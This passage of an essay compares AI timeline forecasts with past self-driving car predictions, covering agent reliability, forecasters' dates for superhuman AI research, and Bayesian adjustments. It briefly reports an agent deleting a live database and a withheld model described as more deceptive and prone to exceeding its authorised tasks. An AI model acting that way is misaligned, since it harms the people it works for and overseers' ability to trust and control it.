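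The extrapolation exaggerates the gap because METR's 27-hour horizon is for 50% success. The table above puts the 80% horizon at 5 to 9 hours, which is still about 25 to 45 times the 12 minutes Naam derives for OpenAI in practice. Ord's model also overestimates the 80% horizon. If agents complete 46% of three-hour tasks, it predicts about 52 minutes, more than four times Naam's figure.

Part of this shortfall may have little to do with the agents. Some requests in a real company are impossible as written, because a file is missing or the idea doesn't work. If a fifth of requests were like that at every task length, even a perfect agent would have no 80% horizon. Naam also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations imply. That is the best evidence here for slow gains in reliability, though it covers only four months, and researchers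 may have given the agents harder work as the agents improved.

Smaller tests also found that models struggle to produce finished work. The research organisation Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own staff's work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra...*). METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful (Newsroom America, 2026, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. However, Kinniment and colleagues find that models are improving on tasks that are hard to score, so these weaknesses may not be permanent.

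Karpathy's description of agents that "just don't work" is out of date for many research tasks, a little over a year after he gave it. His estimate of a decade is harder to judge, because agents have advanced fastest on work that a computer can check, and an intern's job includes a lot of work that can't be checked that way.

### Where agents resemble cars

How closely an agent's work resembles driving depends on how serious a mistake would be, how easily someone can catch it and whether the agent can try again. The ratings below are judgments about typical cases.

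| Work | Cost of an error | Checking | Another try | Resemblance to driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proving theorems | Wasted computing | Automatic, once someone has stated the theorem formally | Almost unlimited | Very weak |
| Writing code for review | Usually a delay, but high if a flaw reaches customers | Tests, proofs and reviewers catch many errors | Yes, until release | Weak before release, stronger afterwards |
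| Choosing research directions | Months of wasted work | Slow and open to dispute | Yes, but each takes months | Moderate |
| Managing customers' accounts | Lost money or leaked data | Often only after the agent has acted | Sometimes | Strong |
| Directing air traffic | Deaths | Almost no time | Rarely | Very strong |

Karpathy's comparison with driving fits best when companies let agents act directly on things that matter, such as running software, which they can often choose not to do. While an agent is still writing code, the company can test it, reject it or ask for another version. But if the agent can change the live system without approval, its first mistake can delete a database, as Replit's agent did.

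It is less clear whether AI agents will improve slowly at choosing research directions. An agent that picks a poor experiment can pick another, so it doesn't need to be right almost every time. But it may take months to find out whether a choice was good, and reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training behind many recent gains in coding and mathematics, works best when answers are quick to check. Driving software had a related problem because it had to learn largely on real roads.

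Companies can set operating limits for agents that handle customers' accounts, as Waymo did for its cars. Pan and colleagues recommend instructing an agent as carefully as a junior employee while giving it no more access than an untrusted program. An airline might let its agent change a seat or refund up to $100, and require a person to approve anything beyond that. GPT-5 succeeded every time on many tasks, which suggests that such limits could work well if the airline can identify those tasks in advance.

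Agents would then gain permissions for this kind of work one at a time, much as robotaxis have spread city by city. Pan and colleagues count it as a success when an agent recognises that it is unsure and passes the case to a person. Agents would have a large advantage over cars here, because a customer can usually wait an hour for that person to answer, while a car in a live traffic lane may have only seconds.

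## Are today's AI timeline claims better founded than the driving claims were?

AI agents still fail at much of the work that companies give them, but forecasters have been moving their dates for very capable AI earlier. In November 2026, the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, made one of the sharpest changes. The group became known for *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) in which AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence, far beyond human ability, during 2027.

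### What forecasters now expect

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives the group's new dates for two milestones. One is a "superhuman AI researcher" (SAR), meaning AI that a company would rather use alone than employ a team of the world's best human researchers who had no AI. All the group's forecasters think a SAR will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down a great deal. In August, even the most bullish of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

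They also give a 35% to 65% chance that "top-expert-dominating AI" (TED-AI) will arrive before 2028. They define it as AI that is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, but also describe it as AI that can automate all white-collar work. A system that could do any office job but couldn't drive would fit only the second description.

On 25 November, Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50%, with a provisional estimate of 65%, according to the news site Digg. Legg uses the term for AI that can do the mental tasks people can typically do, which is easier to achieve than TED-AI because it need not outdo experts. TED-AI would also count as Minimal AGI, so it is inconsistent to give TED-AI a higher probability for the same date.

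Demis Hassabis, who also co-founded DeepMind, said in 2026 that he expected AGI within two to three years, or by 2028 or 2029. Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'It's Soon'* that Hassabis uses AGI to mean human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities. Hassabis also proposed an "Einstein Test", in which an AI trained only on what people knew in 1911 would have to work out general relativity. Very few people could pass that test, so Hassabis seems to have a much higher standard in mind than Legg, and his later date does not necessarily mean they disagree.

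Paul Christiano, who lost the bet on robotaxis in ten cities, now sees a one in three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year, if nobody slows development down (Patel, *Paul Christiano*, 2026). Patel, the podcaster who interviewed Karpathy in 2025, would have said earlier in 2026 that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away, but in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026) he expects it by 2030.

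Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, is one of the sceptics. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that Erdil gives about a 20% chance that AI will surpass every human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. He also made two forecasts that anyone can check in a year. He expects that by then AI will beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

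Others reject the 2027 date but don't think AI is far off. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks a SAR in 2027 is less than 50% likely, "but not so far under". Today's sceptics are therefore much closer to the optimists than the engineers who thought Christiano's bet was crazy were in 2016.

### Ford's announcement and the AI Futures update

The table below puts five questions to Ford's 2016 announcement and to the AI Futures Project's update.

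| Question | Ford, August 2016 | AI Futures Project, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What exactly is predicted? | A high-volume Level 4 car without a steering wheel or pedals, in a ride service in 2021 | A SAR in 2027, and perhaps TED-AI before 2028 |
| Is there a probability? | No | "Likely" for a SAR, 35% to 65% for TED-AI |
| Which measured trend supports it? | Ford published none | Faster progress at Anthropic, and several related trends |
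| What lies between the thing measured and the thing promised? | The whole gap between test cars and a driverless service | Work that is hard to score, and every field outside AI research |
| Who gains if people believe it? | Ford, in its dealings with investors, engineers and partners | Campaigners for a slowdown, and perhaps Anthropic |

Ford's announcement does better on the first question, because anyone could see in 2021 that Ford had no such service. Whether an AI counts as a SAR depends on what a company would choose if it had to, and companies are unlikely to face that choice in public. The AI Futures Project does better on the second question, because it gives percentages that readers can score.

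The largest difference is in the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the main basis for the new dates. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes how a small team spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic. The team examined data on computing, staffing, and the performance of released and unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. It tentatively estimated that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration.

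Lifland and colleagues take this to mean that AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast. That fits 2^0.8, or about 1.74, which is what 80% of a doubling comes to on a multiplicative scale. They then estimate in several ways when a SAR will arrive:

- Extending the recent improvement in "research taste", roughly the ability to choose good experiments, in a straight line gives July or September 2027.
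- Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI has automated give late 2027.
- Researchers' own reports of how much AI speeds up their work give mid-2028.
- The group's full model, limited to runs that match METR's estimate, gives a median of February 2027.

These methods probably agree more closely than independent ones would, because several of them use data from Anthropic. If that data is misleading, those methods will all be wrong in the same direction, just as one shared mistake may explain most of the missed driving deadlines.

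METR's estimate is also uncertain. Progress was between 1.1 and 2.9 times as fast as before, depending on how the team analysed the benchmarks, and only 1.4 times as fast when the team included other companies' models. Readers cannot resolve this uncertainty themselves, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company said it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers.

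The economist Karthik Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, offers another explanation for part of the acceleration. METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training, but not in the power used for experiments. He calculates that experimental computing at twice its trend level would by itself have made progress 1.24 times as fast. If the true acceleration was 1.4, AI and everything else would account for a factor of only 1.13 (1.4/1.24). If the acceleration was 2, they would account for a factor of 1.61, which is still a lot.

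Tadepalli also distrusts what staff say about their own productivity. In informal polls at Anthropic, staff reported speed-ups of up to 12 times. He calculates that if the speed-up were even sevenfold, the company would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best AI models. OpenAI asked its researchers a more concrete question, which was what share of their team's staff they would give up to use the latest AI instead of GPT-5.2. The median answer was 40%, which by his calculation implies a speed-up of only about 1.3 times. But GPT-5.2 was already a useful assistant, and that figure leaves out whatever help researchers got from it.

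The AI Futures Project's previous forecasts are another reason for caution. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their dates had hardly changed. Even their most aggressive forecast then gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress 1.7-fold by November. Either that unlikely speedup has happened, or the model describes poorly how AI speeds up research. The group has not yet worked out why the model was wrong, but still uses it, with some runs filtered out, for the earliest of its new dates.

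Still, the group revises its forecasts, whereas Musk announced the same date every year. In early 2026 Kokotajlo's median forecast for an "automated coder", AI that a company would rather keep than all its human software engineers, was late 2029. In April he moved it to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

The group's incentives also differ from Ford's. It has no product to sell, but it wants developers to pause or slow down, and an early date makes that more urgent, so it has a reason to prefer alarming evidence. Anthropic does have a product to sell, and it is preparing to sell shares. Cotra (2026) notes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic's filing for investors warned that the company "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic AI-driven acceleration. Investors may see that as a reason to buy,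 although it also invites tighter regulation.

### AI forecasts that have already fallen due

Selective examples can make AI forecasters look foolish or wise, so the scores below come mainly from two complete lists: the questions that a survey's organisers wrote before the results were known, and every prediction marked as settled in a public ledger by September 2026.

AI Digest surveyed 421 people on their forecasts for the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median answers with the results. The respondents were not typical, since half expected machines to be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

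| Measure | Median forecast | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research problems (1 = human experts) | 1.1 | 1.13 | About right |
| FrontierMath, very hard maths problems | 40% | 40.7% | About right |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixes to real software | 88% | 80.9% | Too fast |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | 60% | 72.6% | Too slow |
| Cybench, cybersecurity competitions | 62% | 82% | Too slow |
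| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | Much too slow |
| Americans who call computers or technology the country's most important problem | 2% | 0.6% | Too high |

The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its risk ratings in four areas. OpenAI dropped one area, persuasion, and raised its ratings in the other three. The median forecasts for those three increases were 60%, 30% and 65%, for an average Brier score of 0.26. Even people who expected rapid progress did no better than if they had answered 50% to each question, mainly because they underestimated how much AI could help with biological and similar weapons.

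The other list gives a much less flattering picture. The AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five of its eleven predictions by early September, and only one was right: that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025. The four misses were:

- Geoffrey Hinton's claim that hospitals would soon have no need of radiologists.
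- Musk's claim that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025.
- The claim by Anthropic's Dario Amodei that AI would be writing 90% of code in 2025.
- The claim by OpenAI's Sam Altman that agents would join the workforce in 2025.

The ledger selects the "loudest" predictions, so it probably exaggerates how often people in the field are wrong, much as headlines did with self-driving cars. Two of the misses also deserve some credit. Altman wrote only that agents "may" join the workforce. Amodei's figure was wrong for code in general, but by the end of 2026 AI was writing most of the code at the leading AI companies.

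The largest errors in the opposite direction were about mathematics. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the Forecasting Research Institute scored a tournament it had held in 2022. Experts had given AI an 8.6% chance of winning Olympiad gold by 2025, and superforecasters, who have excellent records on other subjects, had given it 2.3%. AI did win gold, so the superforecasters' forecast gets a Brier score of 0.95, slightly worse than the 0.90 that Brooks's prediction about an unrestricted taxi service would get at an assumed probability of 5%.

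More than 1,000 AI researchers did no better in December 2024. According to *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), their median date for AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics was about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, though nobody had formally validated the solution when he wrote. The computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge found with Claude came in November, about 28 years before the researchers' median date. Todd had given such a result only a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

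Todd, who argued in 2025 that AGI might well arrive by 2030, thinks only company leaders were generally too optimistic, and that they were only slightly so. He suggests that readers should have expected whatever the leaders promised within six months to take six to eighteen months.

The errors seem to depend on the kind of forecast. When forecasters predicted scores on problems with checkable answers, they were usually about right or underestimated progress. Those who made bold predictions that AI would take over people's work, such as reading scans, writing nearly all code or doing an employee's job, expected this too soon. The SAR and TED-AI forecasts are about AI taking over people's work, but the evidence for them comes largely from tasks with checkable answers.

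*AI 2027* made both measurable and descriptive predictions for 2025, and its authors have graded them. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at roughly 65% of the scenario's speed by early 2026, a figure they later raised to about 75%. Most of the descriptive predictions were on schedule.

The same measure gives rough results for driving forecasts. Sergey Brin expected ordinary people to experience self-driving cars within 60 months, and Waymo opened to the public after 97, so progress ran at 62% of the forecast speed. For GM's forecast of robotaxis in 2019, the figure is about 49%. By this measure, *AI 2027* was only slightly more accurate than Brin. But the comparison makes the driving forecasts look better than they were, because it leaves out Ford, Nissan and everyone else whose prediction never came true.

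### The mood of 2018

In January 2025, the mood in the AI industry felt to the journalist Timothy B. Lee much like the mood in the self-driving industry in 2018, he wrote in *What if AI timelines are too aggressive?* (2025). Lee had covered self-driving cars closely because he thought they were about to become a large business, and he remembered his excitement when Fiat Chrysler announced that Waymo would buy up to 62,000 minivans.

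Within a year, events supported the comparison as a warning about bold dates. Agents did not do employees' jobs in 2025, and AI did not become smarter than every human. Lee was right that many people in an excited industry can be wrong about what will happen in the next year.

But the AI industry has not stalled as the self-driving industry did after 2018. Two years after the minivan order, Waymo had fewer than 1,000 vehicles in total and had not yet opened its driverless service to the public. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue grew from about $6.4 billion at the end of 2024, by Epoch AI's estimate, to about $100 billion by July 2026, according to Todd. Superforecasters had not expected it to reach $90 billion until the end of the year. Over roughly the same period, METR's time horizon rose from about an hour to as much as 27 hours.

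The resemblance between AI and self-driving cars was probably weak from the start. In 2018 self-driving companies were raising money for a service that hardly anyone could buy. A robotaxi company had to reach a very high standard of safety before it could earn anything from driverless rides. AI companies in early 2025 already had paying customers, who could judge whether an unreliable chatbot was worth the price.

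### When AI speeds up AI research

AI that helps with AI research could speed up the development of its successor, which would then help even more. A better self-driving car does little to help engineers design the next one. It collects more data, but only as fast as it can drive in traffic.

This can make a large difference to a forecast. Suppose some milestone is ten years away at the old pace of research. If researchers work at twice that pace from now on, they will reach it in five years. If their speed is double the old pace today and doubles again every year, the progress they make in *t* years, measured in years at the old pace, is

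2 · (2^t − 1) / ln 2

This reaches ten after only 2.2 years. Cotra does a more detailed version of this calculation and finds that a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds.

The result changes if AI cannot speed up every part of the work. Suppose three of the ten years are spent waiting, perhaps for patients to respond to a drug or for a robot to gain experience in real kitchens. The milestone then takes at least three years, however fast the AI works. Self-driving cars had this kind of bottleneck, since Waymo still needed to drive real miles after simulating billions.

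Tadepalli points out that METR's evidence concerns the automation of AI research, while people who expect a long wait for superintelligence mostly doubt that this automation will quickly lead to it. They think AI will need data from other fields that it cannot collect quickly. If they are right, a SAR could arrive in 2027 and TED-AI much later. Lifland and colleagues expect a short gap because they treat TED-AI largely as one more achievement of AI research. The history of driving gives the doubters some support, though many office jobs produce results far sooner than a road test does.

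There is also some evidence that having the best internal models does not give a company a runaway lead. Google DeepMind seemed to have fallen well behind OpenAI and Anthropic, but its newest public models are competitive again. Tadepalli argues that this recovery would be surprising if AI assistance now determined how fast a company advances. DeepMind may have had other advantages, such as Google's computing power, so the recovery weakens the case for very strong acceleration but does not rule it out.

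### When developers hold models back

OpenAI planned to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but shelved it after safety tests. Saachi Jain, a safety chief at OpenAI, said the model fell short of the company's standards for alignment, or how reliably a model does what its developers intend. Reuters reported the decision in September, citing the Wall Street Journal, which wrote that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

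This made customers wait a month or two longer for a new product, about as long as robotaxi permits may have delayed Waymo in San Diego. But an AI company can use an unreleased model for its own research, whereas a robotaxi without a permit cannot carry passengers. Holding back a release may therefore do little to delay a SAR. To delay it substantially, developers would have to train fewer powerful models or stop using them for research.

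Unreleased models also make forecasts harder to score. Everyone could see that Ford had no robotaxis in 2021. If a company had a SAR in late 2027 and kept it secret, outsiders could mark a correct forecast as wrong.

The AI Futures Project's forecast is conditional on developers not deliberately slowing down, which creates a similar difficulty. Musk's recent forecasts depended on regulators' approval in much the same way. The condition is reasonable, since many people, including the forecasters, are calling for a slowdown. But readers planning for 2028 need a probability that accounts for a possible slowdown. Suppose TED-AI has a 50% chance without a slowdown and a 20% chance with one, and the chance of a slowdown is 30%. The overall probability is then 0.7 × 50% + 0.3 × 20%, or 41%.

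### Ability comes before use

Even if TED-AI arrived on time, it might not have replaced many workers by 2028. The forecast is about what AI will be able to do, and companies still use much less than current models offer. A quarter of American businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in December 2026. Among computing and publishing firms, the share is above 60%. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 37% of companies reported that AI had affected their operating profit at all, the same share as before.

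These surveys are weak evidence of how much AI can do, because they count a business that uses it to draft the occasional email the same as one that has handed most of its programming to agents. They do show that a forecaster can be right about AI's abilities while most companies' accounts change little.

In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues that no milestone companies reach in the laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work. He takes seriously the possibility of AI improving itself, but expects that people will have to adapt as jobs change. The spread of robotaxis fits this view. Six years after Waymo opened its driverless service, people still drive most Lyft cars.

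AI agents could spread faster than robotaxis. Waymo has to buy and equip a car for every few dozen rides a day, whereas an AI company can offer a new model to all its customers at once if it has enough computing power. Office software therefore has no close equivalent to the three years or so it would have taken to build a large robotaxi fleet. But companies still have to reorganise their work, check the results and decide who is responsible for mistakes, which probably takes longer in a hospital than in a software firm.

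### How much should the driving record lower a forecast?

Suppose someone gives an AI forecast a 50% chance of coming true, and has not yet taken self-driving cars into account. Bayes' rule shows how the driving record should change that number:

new odds = old odds × P(driving record if the AI forecast is right) / P(driving record if the AI forecast is wrong)

The "driving record" here means that nearly all executives in a promising field missed their forecast dates. A 50% chance means odds of 1 to 1, so the result depends entirely on the fraction, which depends on how alike the two cases are. The probabilities below are only illustrations.

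This estimate makes the strong assumption that the same habits and incentives lie behind both sets of forecasts. If the AI forecast is right, those habits can't be very misleading, so there was perhaps a 20% chance that the driving forecasts would fail so widely. If the AI forecast is wrong, that chance was perhaps 80%. Starting from even odds, the odds that the AI forecast is right become 0.2/0.8, or 1 to 4, so its probability falls from 50% to 20%.

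If the driving forecasts failed mostly for reasons specific to driving, such as the danger of a single mistake on the road, their failure is only weak evidence against the AI forecast. That failure would have had perhaps a 50% chance of happening if the AI forecast is right and 60% if it is wrong. Even odds on the AI forecast would then become 5 to 6, lowering its probability only from 50% to about 45%.

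Applying the rule separately to each of the ten missed deadlines would be a serious mistake, because it would treat them as independent. It would cut the forecast to less than one in a million on the strong assumption, and to 14% even on the weak one. The executives may well have shared one mistake, so their failures should count as little more than one piece of evidence. A forecaster who has already allowed for self-driving cars should not lower the forecast further.

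The weak assumption seems closer to the truth for AI that does research in mathematics or software, where agents can try again and computers can check much of the work. TED-AI would also have to do jobs where mistakes are serious and hard to spot, so the driving record should count for more. A fraction of one half, between the two examples, would lower a 50% forecast to 33%.

Past AI forecasts are a closer comparison than the driving forecasts, and they suggest a different kind of correction. The middle of the AI Futures Project's range for TED-AI is a 50% chance by the end of 2027, about 14 months after the update. If progress again runs at 65% of the speed the group expects, the 50% date moves to August 2028. If it takes three times as long as forecast, which is the slow end of Todd's rule for company leaders, the date moves to spring 2030. Those corrections are based largely on benchmarks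 and company announcements, so they may be too small for a forecast about nearly all expert work.
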